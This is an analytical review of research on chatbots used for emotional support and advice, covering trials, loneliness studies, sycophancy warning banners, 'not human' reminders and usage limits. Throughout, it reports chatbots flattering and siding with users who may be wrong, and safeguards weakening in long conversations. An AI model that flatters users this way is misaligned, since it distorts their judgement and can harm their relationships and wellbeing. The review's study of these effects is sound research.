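Kuta and colleagues tested ChatGPT itself, dividing 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment into three groups. One group had nine conversations with ChatGPT over three weeks about whatever was bothering them, another had nine sessions with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, and the third used no chatbot for support. On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, scores fell 2.5 points more in the ChatGPT group (*d* = −0.44) and 2.7 points more in the ChatMind group than in the group without a chatbot. Neither chatbot was clearly better than the other, but the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a difference.

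The ChatGPT result is encouraging but uncertain. The 2.5-point difference is smaller than the change of about 3.3 points that researchers commonly regard as the smallest that matters to a patient on this questionnaire. Anxiety, well-being and a second measure of depression showed no significant improvement. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if ChatGPT had no effect. But the team compared ChatGPT with no chatbot on four outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125, and the result would not be significant at that level. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and those who liked AI from the start were more likely to stay in the study.

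UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with 296 university students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted another first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam worked no better than writing the diary entries, although Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that people also need to give support to feel less lonely, and chatbots don't need support.

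Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, and that may be what matters to someone trying to get through a bad night. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so the results may differ for someone more isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

### Three in four people said they followed the advice

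Many users want advice more than comfort. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after users get it. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They asked 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

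Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that people say yes to this question easily, but the gap of 16 percentage points is still substantial. Even among participants who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

Discussing a problem with the chatbot did not make people happier than the control group, who chatted with it about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and both groups felt roughly as they had at the start. People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives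 are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

This is the largest trial of personal advice from a general-purpose chatbot discussed here, and it gives little support to the idea that such advice improves people's lives. But it isn't a good test of what people in need would lose without it. The participants came from the general population and talked about a problem because the study asked them to, so many had little room to improve. The study also had no group without a chatbot. And well-being after three weeks is an odd measure of relationship advice, because someone who rightly ends a bad relationship may still feel miserable for months.

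The trial found little sign of harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety by the follow-up, but the rate was much the same whether they had discussed problems or hobbies. An automatic filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. These results are reassuring about a single short conversation, but not about months of confiding in a chatbot without such a filter. If most people act on the advice they get, the value of access depends on how good the advice is.

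### What users say they value

People who confide in chatbots describe benefits that a well-being score may not capture. Use of Therabot rose at times such as the middle of the night, when a human therapist would be asleep. Jacobson thinks users were comfortable partly because a chatbot "won't judge them". Research that Kuta and colleagues cite gives this some support, finding that people who believe they are talking to a computer disclose more and worry less about what the listener thinks of them than people who believe a human is listening.

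Other users want to think something through before they involve anyone else. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people using general-purpose chatbots to organise their thoughts and reflect on personal problems, as well as to cope with distress. Anthropic says some people ask Claude how to talk to someone they have a crush on. Used like this, a chatbot helps people prepare for a difficult conversation without replacing it, as long as they go on to have it.

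Some users say that the validation itself helps. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation wrote that affirming replies had helped them through crises or helped them recognise that someone was abusing them. A few credited the chatbot with saving their lives. One user compared its replies to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client whatever they say or do.

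The comparison with Rogers holds only in part. A therapist can accept a client who shouted at his wife without telling him that she deserved it, but a sycophantic chatbot accepts him and endorses what he did.

The point about abuse is stronger. Anthropic is probably right that Claude shouldn't call a partner manipulative on one person's word, but some partners are abusive, and some victims blame themselves. A chatbot that kept urging such a victim to consider the partner's perspective could do more damage than a flattering one, and it cannot easily tell whether it is talking to such a victim.

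Nobody can verify what anonymous Reddit users say about their lives, and people who enjoy ChatGPT are more likely to join a forum about it. Opinion there was still divided. Using a rough word-based count, Noshin and colleagues classed about 10% of the discussion as positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.5% as negative. Some users described their attachment to the chatbot's praise as an addiction.

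### Better than what?

Whether a chatbot helps someone depends on what they would have done without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot measure this from transcripts, and the evidence differs depending on which alternative the chatbot is compared with.

There is little evidence that a chatbot can replace a therapist. The Therabot trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, and the evidence for general-purpose chatbots is weaker. If the result from Kuta and colleagues holds up, talking to ChatGPT may reduce depression slightly compared with doing nothing.

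For people who would otherwise turn to strangers online, a chatbot may be an improvement. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts ranked chatbot advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit for effectiveness and warmth. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots side with the user far more often than Reddit readers do, so experts can apparently rate advice highly even when it is too agreeable. The experts in the two studies judged how good the advice looked, and nobody followed up on whether it worked.

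It is much harder for a chatbot to match a friend. Besides the UBC trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for just one. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was still there two weeks after the study (0.16). The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would previously have asked a chatbot.

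People in the experiment seem to have been a little better off socially without AI, though their mood and general well-being did not change. This is a real objection to the case for access, but the experiment mostly measured the effect of giving up a work tool. Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The team also admitted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who relied on it too heavily to accept, and a restriction might hurt those people most.

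### One restriction, two groups

Suppose that 1,000 people talk to a chatbot on bad evenings. Of these, 700 have a friend they could call and 300 have nobody. We can score how each person feels the next morning from 0 to 10. All of them score 5 after talking to the chatbot. A friend would do them more good and bring them to 6, while a night alone with the problem would leave them at 3. The developer now blocks these conversations. The numbers are invented, but they show what can happen:

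| Group | People | With the chatbot | After the block | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a friend, and calls | 700 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Has nobody | 300 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The average change is:

(700 × 1 − 300 × 2) / 1,000 = +0.1

On average, the block helps very slightly. Researchers who reported only this average would probably conclude that the block made no difference, even though it helped 700 people and left 300 considerably worse off. With these scores, the average becomes negative once more than a third of users have nobody to call.

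The calculation also assumes that everyone who has a friend calls them. If only half do and the others sit alone with the problem, 350 people gain one point and 650 lose two, so the average change is −0.95. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants in the 14-day group of their experiment how their social lives had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change. More people may have turned to others without mentioning it, but we can't assume that users will replace a chatbot with a friend.

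There is some evidence that isolated people get more out of chatbots. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026), Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, by 1.61 points on a short loneliness questionnaire among people with weak ties to family and friends, and by 0.67 points among people with strong ones. A survey taken at one moment can't show that the chatbot made anyone less lonely. Among those who used AI for companionship, the more emotionally dependent users were lonelier, so heavy reliance may not be a good sign even for isolated people.

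Developers usually can't tell which users could call a friend and which have nobody, so they have to choose one rule for both groups unless the chatbot asks. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional, but the other 78% may have had support and not mentioned it.

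## Do warnings protect users?

A developer who can't tell which users have a friend to call may prefer warnings because they leave the chatbot available to everyone. A warning adds only a line of text, and adults can still decide whether to keep talking. The developer also doesn't have to check users' ages or guess who is vulnerable. If warnings worked well, stronger measures would be hard to justify for most users.

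Fact-checkers' warning labels make people believe and share false news less, according to Martel and Rand (2024), whom Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The labels worked even on people who distrust fact-checkers, which is encouraging for developers, since many users may distrust developers too. Legislators have also taken up the idea of warning labels for chatbots.

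A fact-checker's label applies to one claim that somebody has checked, but nobody has checked who was right in a user's quarrel. A sycophancy warning can therefore only describe how the chatbot tends to behave, and the user has to work out what that means for a particular reply.

### What a warned user should conclude

Take a man who thinks it equally likely that he was right or wrong in a row with his sister. A frank friend would side with him 80% of the time if he was right and 20% of the time if he was wrong. If the friend does side with him, the probability that he was right becomes:

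(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

A sycophantic chatbot might side with him 95% of the time if he was right and 90% of the time if he was wrong. Its agreement should hardly move him:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

A sycophancy warning can help the man by stopping him from counting the chatbot's agreement as evidence, even if it doesn't persuade him that he was wrong. With these invented numbers, an unwarned man may treat the chatbot like the frank friend and come away 80% sure he was right. If he heeds the warning, he stays at about 51%.

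### Three banners above a chat

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warnings have this effect in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant discussed an ambiguous dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight turns, as in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*.

Everyone talked to the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and not to suggest steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups, and it stayed on screen throughout:

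- The control group saw no banner.
- One group saw an AI disclosure: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- One group saw a sycophancy warning. After stating that the chatbot was AI, it continued: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- One group saw an impact warning, which added to the sycophancy warning that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

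The AI disclosure banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, presumably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that telling people an AI had written a reply did not weaken its influence.

Both the sycophancy warning and the impact warning made people think less of the chatbot, but all the effects were small. The largest was on moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty. It was 0.18 standard deviations lower with the sycophancy warning than with no banner, and 0.16 lower with the impact warning. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 with either warning, as did its perceived objectivity. People were also less inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions (*d* = −0.15 with the sycophancy warning and −0.11 with the impact warning). Only the impact warning lowered their rating of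 the replies' quality (*d* = −0.14).

However, none of the banners made a statistically significant difference to how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore offer "a false sense of protection".

### Small benefits that the experiment could not rule out

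A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a warning does nothing or that the study was too small to detect its effect. To tell these apart, the researchers decided before the experiment that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) lay below an improvement of 0.15.

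An improvement means a lower score for perceived rightness and a higher one for repair intent. By this criterion, the six results come out as follows:

| Banner | Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Largest improvement in the interval | Meaningful benefit ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Perceived rightness | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | 0.15 | Borderline |
| Sycophancy warning | Perceived rightness | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | 0.19 | No |
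| Impact warning | Perceived rightness | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | 0.20 | No |
| AI disclosure | Repair intent | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Sycophancy warning | Repair intent | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | 0.17 | No |
| Impact warning | Repair intent | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | 0.09 | Yes |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the researchers' own standard for "no meaningful effect". Three are inconclusive, including both results for the sycophancy warning, the banner a developer would be most likely to use. In the abstract, the researchers say only that warnings do "not reliably reduce" sycophancy's influence, but the paper's title claims more than the data support.

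The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the title suggests. The impact warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and perceived rightness by 0.09, which was not, but the two effects are almost the same size. The contrast is clearer for moral trust, and for repair intent, which did not improve after the impact warning.

The study was large by the usual standards, but detecting small effects takes even larger samples. An experiment with about 650 people per group would miss a true effect of 0.09 more than 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 1,900 people per group.

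If the warnings did have an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, they would change ratings of perceived rightness by about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The most optimistic value in the table, 0.20, would be 0.3 points. In the *Science* experiment, the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots left people 1.04 points apart, so even at the most optimistic value, a banner would undo less than a third of that gap. Some of the gap may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure they were right, in which case the warning would offset a larger share of the sycophantic chatbot's effect.

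The banner experiment can't settle this because every group talked to the sycophantic chatbot. Without a group that talked to a neutral one, we can't tell how much sycophancy influenced these participants or how much of that influence a warning removed. Participants also didn't rate their own conduct before the chat. Someone like the man who quarrelled with his sister should return to his earlier view after reading the warning, but the study didn't record that view.

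For the same reason, the paper's claim that the warnings were "offsetting" inflated trust is premature. Warned users trusted the chatbot a little less than unwarned users did, but they may still have trusted it far more than they would have trusted a neutral one.

### Warnings in political talk

*Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) studied political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it found that warning labels did not stop a sycophantic chatbot from making people overconfident.

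Neither experiment found a warning that clearly protected people's judgement, whether about their own quarrels or about politics. Warnings like these probably have little or no effect on judgement.

### Why people might distrust the chatbot and still follow it

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations, though their experiment wasn't designed to test them. One is that sycophancy influences people through feelings that a warning doesn't change, so someone can know that the chatbot agrees with everyone and still feel better after talking to it. Participants rated how far the chatbot had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and none of the banners lowered these ratings. In earlier work on sycophantic advice, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel most understood.

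This explanation fits the data, but the experiment shows only that feeling understood and perceived rightness both persisted despite the warning, not that one caused the other. Researchers could test this by comparing a chatbot that is warm but takes no side with one that takes the user's side coldly. Cheng and colleagues found that using a warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to perceived rightness, which counts somewhat against warmth being responsible. However, a coldly worded reply that takes your side may still leave you feeling understood.

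Similarly, *Insincere flattery actually works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010), a study of flattery between people, found that flattery still influences those who recognise it as insincere. The paper explains this with "dual attitudes", meaning that someone can hold a considered opinion and a more spontaneous one at the same time. A warned user might therefore rate the chatbot as less honest when asked, because the question invites reflection, and still leave the conversation feeling vindicated.

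Alternatively, users may believe the warning but think it applies to somebody else, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The banner's phrase "even when you are wrong" may encourage this, because it doesn't seem to apply to someone who is sure of being right. Research on preventive health similarly suggests that people act on a risk only when they feel personally at risk. Few users probably feel at risk from a chatbot, although Cheng and colleagues argue from their results that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable or technologically naive people.

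It may also be that users don't know what the flattery does to them. In HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the banner study, says users are aware of the flattery but not that it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. The impact warning partly filled this gap and did no better than the shorter sycophancy warning. However, it mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, not users becoming too sure of themselves.

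Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could backfire by making people feel they understand the chatbot, which can lead them to rely on it more. This is the least convincing of their explanations. If warned users felt safer, we'd expect them to trust the chatbot more and be keener to return, but they trusted it less and were less keen to return. The title of one of the two papers cited for the idea, Puppart and Aru (2025), reports only that a short lesson about AI did *not reduce* over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT answers.

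A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on feelings or biases, is that a chatbot gives reasons as well as a verdict. It may tell the man who quarrelled with his sister that he had asked her twice not to bring the subject up, and that anyone would have lost patience. A warning can lead him to discount the verdict, but he still has the reasons, and they may even be true. The reply probably leaves out his sister's side, since sycophantic replies mention the other person's perspective less often. Warning users that the chatbot may be biased doesn't supply what the reply left out.

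People can also be harmed by a chatbot even when they understand its flaws. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues, who had health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT agrees with everything. The user knew that asking for figures about illnesses would set off a spiral, but asked anyway. The chatbot supplied the figures, and the user remained stuck. This user already knew the risks, so a warning would not have given them new information.

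### Teaching users what to do

A warning tells people that there is a problem but not how to deal with it. It could also advise them to ask the chatbot a question instead of telling it what they think. In an experiment reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question. They were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain or made the statement in the first person.

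"I was obviously right to leave the party" is likely to get a more flattering answer than "Was it rude to leave the party?" When the researchers told a model to turn statements into questions before answering, sycophancy fell significantly, and by more than when they told it not to be sycophantic. Users can also rephrase their own statements as questions.

Users may also need to be careful about how much of their case they present. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* summarises a study of medical questions in which models often went along with users' mistaken beliefs, and did so more when the user's message included evidence. That is reasonable when the evidence is good, but in a quarrel, all the evidence comes from one of the people involved. Users who describe the incident in great detail to be fair may only make the chatbot more likely to agree with them.

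The Reddit users had found their own methods. Some asked about things they already knew or compared the answers of several chatbots. Others told the chatbot to take on a more critical persona. Most of these checks work better for facts than for quarrels, because users need something to compare the answer with. But some users pretended to be a different person, which could work well in a conflict. The man could start a new conversation and describe the row as his sister would. If the chatbot agrees with her version as readily as it agreed with his, he learns that its agreement is very little evidence that he is right. Unlike a general warning, this test applies to his own case, and he has to think through her version to write it down.

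Members of a forum about ChatGPT probably know more about chatbots than most people, so others may not think of such checks. In a study of 24 people by Bo et al. (2025), most failed to notice that a chatbot was excessively sycophantic. A developer could suggest one of these techniques in a notice, such as retelling the quarrel from the other side. We don't yet know whether users would follow the suggestion when upset, or whether doing so would help them judge their own conduct more accurately. The UK AISI measured the model's replies, not their effects on users.

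### Could reminders make things worse?

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee) and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo (Michigan State University) argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human could do harm, rather than merely have little effect. New York requires companion chatbots to give such a reminder at least every three hours.

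These reminders are based on the idea that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* disputes this. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and form strong attachments anyway, so a reminder gives them no new information.

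Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may strengthen their attachment to it. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. A reminder of this may lead them to confide more, and people tend to feel closer to those they confide in. Interviewed in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that confiding more would increase the risk to users' privacy, because companion platforms are not bound by the confidentiality rules that apply to therapists.

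The two researchers also worry that reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could distress them. Some users take comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, which researchers have called the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI. For someone who feels that they have nobody else, a reminder every few hours may reinforce that feeling. In the most extreme case, the two researchers fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that it's unclear whether such wishes lead to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health problems cause both.

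This is an opinion paper, not a trial, and its arguments are in tension with each other. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, we might expect a reminder to have no effect, good or bad. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that knowing something is different from being reminded of it at a painful moment. That's plausible, but a supporter of reminders can use the same reasoning, since a notice that contains no new information may still interrupt an absorbing conversation and help someone step back.

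In the banner experiment, the AI disclosure did not make people feel less understood or cared for, or more eager to return. This provides a little evidence that a discreet banner is harmless for most adults in a short conversation, although the researchers did not measure distress or how much people confided. We can infer little from it about how a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for months would react to being told that it cannot feel human emotion.

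*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) gives more reason for concern. People felt less heard when a message was labeled as written by AI. That loss could matter to someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort, though it is far less serious than a crisis.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders, which they expect to do less harm in less emotional conversations. They want research on when to send or pause them. A trial could randomly assign regular users of companion chatbots to reminders with different wordings and timings, then measure loneliness, disclosure and time spent with the chatbot. It could not show whether reminders affect suicide, because suicides are far too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a difference. Until such a trial has been run, their argument is a good reason to avoid sending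 "not human" messages in the middle of a crisis, but not strong evidence against a line of text above the chat.

### Warnings that still need testing

The banners in the experiment were very general. They appeared before the user typed anything and stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote. A more specific warning would appear next to a reply that takes the user's side, and might remind the user that the chatbot has heard only one account and that the other person may remember events differently. This would be closer to a fact-checker's label, and users would find it harder to dismiss as meant for other people.

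It is hard to know when to show the notice. The best detector that Jiang and colleagues trained would pick the sycophantic reply out of a pair about 70% of the time. A detector of that quality might catch about 65% of sycophantic replies while wrongly flagging about 35% of the others. Suppose a quarter of replies about relationships are sycophantic, the share Anthropic found for whole conversations. Out of 100 replies, the detector would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 26. Most warnings would be false alarms, and users might soon learn to ignore them. It would be easier to detect when a user is describing a quarrel and show the notice every time, but then users couldn't tell from it whether a particular reply was sycophantic.

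A warning could also come after the conversation. At the end of the banner experiment, the researchers told every participant that they had assigned the chatbot its sycophantic stance, which was not an actual judgement of the participant's behaviour. This explanation was much more specific than "may agree with you", and it concerned a conversation the participant had just had. Participants gave their ratings before reading it, so we don't know whether it changed anybody's mind. Researchers could easily test whether even a complete explanation can undo the effect by asking the same questions again afterwards.

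Participants in the banner experiment saw the warning no more than once. Over many conversations, they might stop noticing it, as people do with cookie notices, or they might begin to recognise the pattern after the chatbot takes their side in five quarrels in a row. We can't tell from one conversation which is more likely. The experiment also didn't cover the people at greatest risk. Its participants were mostly between 25 and 44 and were discussing ambiguous disputes, whereas some of the proposed laws are mainly about minors. It is only speculation, but someone in the middle of a delusion might take a warning as one more sign that the company is trying to hide the truth.

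Warnings may also protect people by leading them to use the chatbot less. A user who doesn't come back can't be misled next time, even if the warning didn't improve their judgement the first time. The lower willingness to return is therefore perhaps the most promising result of the banner experiment. But the decrease was small and participants only stated their intentions, so researchers would need to follow people for some weeks to see whether they return less often. They would also need to record what people do instead. Someone who calls a friend is probably better off, but someone with nobody to call may just lose a source of comfort.

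## Do time limits and break reminders help?

If warnings protect people mainly by making them less keen to return, a developer could instead limit use directly. A time limit requires only measuring how long someone uses the chatbot, not detecting which replies are sycophantic. But the limit applies equally to time spent on a quarrel, a delusion or chemistry homework.

### From a pop-up to a locked screen

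The mildest usage limit is a message that the user can dismiss. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted long sessions to ask whether it is a good time for a break. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping. OpenAI did not say how long a session must last to trigger the reminder, only that it would keep adjusting the timing.

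In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with firmer limits that starts automatically when its system identifies or suspects a user under 18. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), the break reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period. Families can also set "quiet hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI says these are optional, and its help page explains that either the teenager or the parent can unlink their accounts at any time. A 15-year-old can presumably escape a parent's limit by unlinking, so the limit depends on the teenager's cooperation.

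Stricter limits cap total time or end the session. Character.AI limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day for a few weeks in 2025, then stopped offering them such chats. From July 2027, California will require both kinds of limit for children who use companion chatbots.

| Measure | Who it covers | When it acts | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminder | All users | During long sessions | Yes, with one click |
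| ChatGPT's reminder for teens | Under-18s | After 90 minutes of use within three hours | Yes |
| ChatGPT's quiet hours | Teens whose families set them | At the chosen times | Not until they end |
| California's session limit | Children using companion chatbots | After one hour of continuous use | Only after a break, unless a parent changes the setting |
| California's daily limit | Children using companion chatbots | After two hours in a day | Not until the next day, unless a parent changes the setting |

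In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media), Torney and Radesky welcome the teen mode but ask for evidence that its measures work. The same request applies to every row of this table. Supporters of limits make two arguments, one about heavy users and one about how chatbots behave in long conversations.

### Heavy users are lonelier, but limits may not help them

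In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial that randomly assigned about 1,000 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chatted for longer each day tended to be lonelier, depend more on the chatbot and socialise less. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, add that the negative outcomes in this trial and a related study occurred mainly among the most isolated participants.

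Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long they chatted, so the link between time and loneliness is only a correlation. It doesn't show that chatting less would make people less lonely. Someone whose relationship has just ended may feel lonely and talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night. Taking away that hour would not undo the breakup, and it might remove some comfort. But if the person was using the hour to avoid calling friends, a limit could help. The trial's correlation would look much the same in both cases.

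Participants in the trial also averaged little more than five minutes a day, so it provides almost no evidence about people who would reach a two-hour cap.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing time limits when they paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, because the researchers decided who gave them up for longer. But the small effect on loneliness came from giving up AI completely, and most participants would presumably never have reached a two-hour cap.

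A direct test would randomly assign regular users to no intervention, break reminders or a time limit. Researchers would need to measure loneliness, contact with other people and total time across all chatbots, since people who used ChatGPT less might only have switched to another service.

Pop-ups in online gambling are a rough comparison for dismissible reminders. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online slot machine that had begun to show players a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 games after the pop-up was introduced, but they were still a small minority of those who saw it. A chatbot's reminder may work better or worse, because its user is having a conversation rather than repeating the same bet. The benefit of stopping is also less certain,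 because another half-hour with a chatbot could do someone either harm or good, whereas a gambler who stops can't lose any more money that session.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

The second argument is that chatbots may become less safe as conversations get longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

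A chatbot bases each reply on its training and the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages about a user's persecutors, those messages make up much of the text behind its next reply. Dohnány and colleagues argue that developers may miss the resulting problems because they often test models on short simulated conversations, while real ones can span days.

To show how beliefs might escalate, the same team ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both a worried employee and the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The researchers chose the personas for both sides, including some chatbot personas that reinforced paranoia, so the simulation can't show how often this would happen with a real person. It does suggest that escalation doesn't have to take hours.

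OpenAI has since tried to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no absolute rates, but we can work out an upper limit. If the first figure is a relative increase, the rate multiplied by 1.5 cannot exceed 100%:

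100% / 1.5 ≈ 67%

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Whether it meant percentage points or a relative increase, the model had been failing in at least a third of these test conversations. The new rate is harder to determine, because a 50% relative increase could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI had also claimed, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and they don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI designed the 2026 test around difficult cases in which the risk became clear only gradually. But they show how much a safeguard's apparent reliability depends on which conversations the developer tests.

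Even if safeguards do weaken in long chats, a break may not restore them. Whether users click "Keep chatting" or take the break and return to the same conversation, all the earlier messages are still in place. To deal with this problem, the developer needs to limit the length of the conversation rather than the time a person spends chatting, because a new conversation starts without the accumulated messages.

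Starting a new chat also loses any warning signs in the earlier messages. Someone may mention wanting to die in one chat and ask a seemingly innocent question about medicines in the next. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" for such cases, which are short notes about serious risks that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In its tests across separate conversations, OpenAI reports improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Ending a long session is therefore safer when notes like these carry over.

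### Harm that arrives before the clock runs out

A chatbot can distort someone's judgement long before any of these limits applies. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, eight turns of chat, which might take a quarter of an hour, shifted how right people thought they were. Someone could have that conversation, send an angry message to their sister and go to bed without seeing a break reminder, let alone one of the three-hourly reminders that some state laws require.

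It's easy to assume that limits are at least well suited to dependence, which builds up slowly. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found small effects at low levels of use. If each of the 12 conversations took 15 minutes, that makes:

12 × 15 / 21 ≈ 9 minutes a day

At that level of use, sycophancy already slightly weakened people's preference for taking personal problems to friends and family. A two-hour cap would not have affected any participant. The difference came from how the chatbot replied, since the sycophantic and neutral groups had the same number of conversations.

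Time limits make more sense for people who use a chatbot for hours at a time, such as some of those in the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied. Those chat histories average about 82 messages per conversation and 20,600 per person. If a message and its reply together take a minute, an average conversation lasted about 41 minutes, so a one-hour session limit would often not have interrupted it, though the longest conversations must have lasted far longer.

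A daily cap might do more. On the same assumption, each person spent an average of about 172 hours with the chatbot. At two hours a day, that would take:

172 / 2 = 86 days

With a cap, exchanging that many messages would have taken nearly three months. A relative might have noticed in that time that something was wrong, and the person would have had to do something else for the rest of each day. We can't tell how many people would have recovered and how many would have become more determined to prove their theory.

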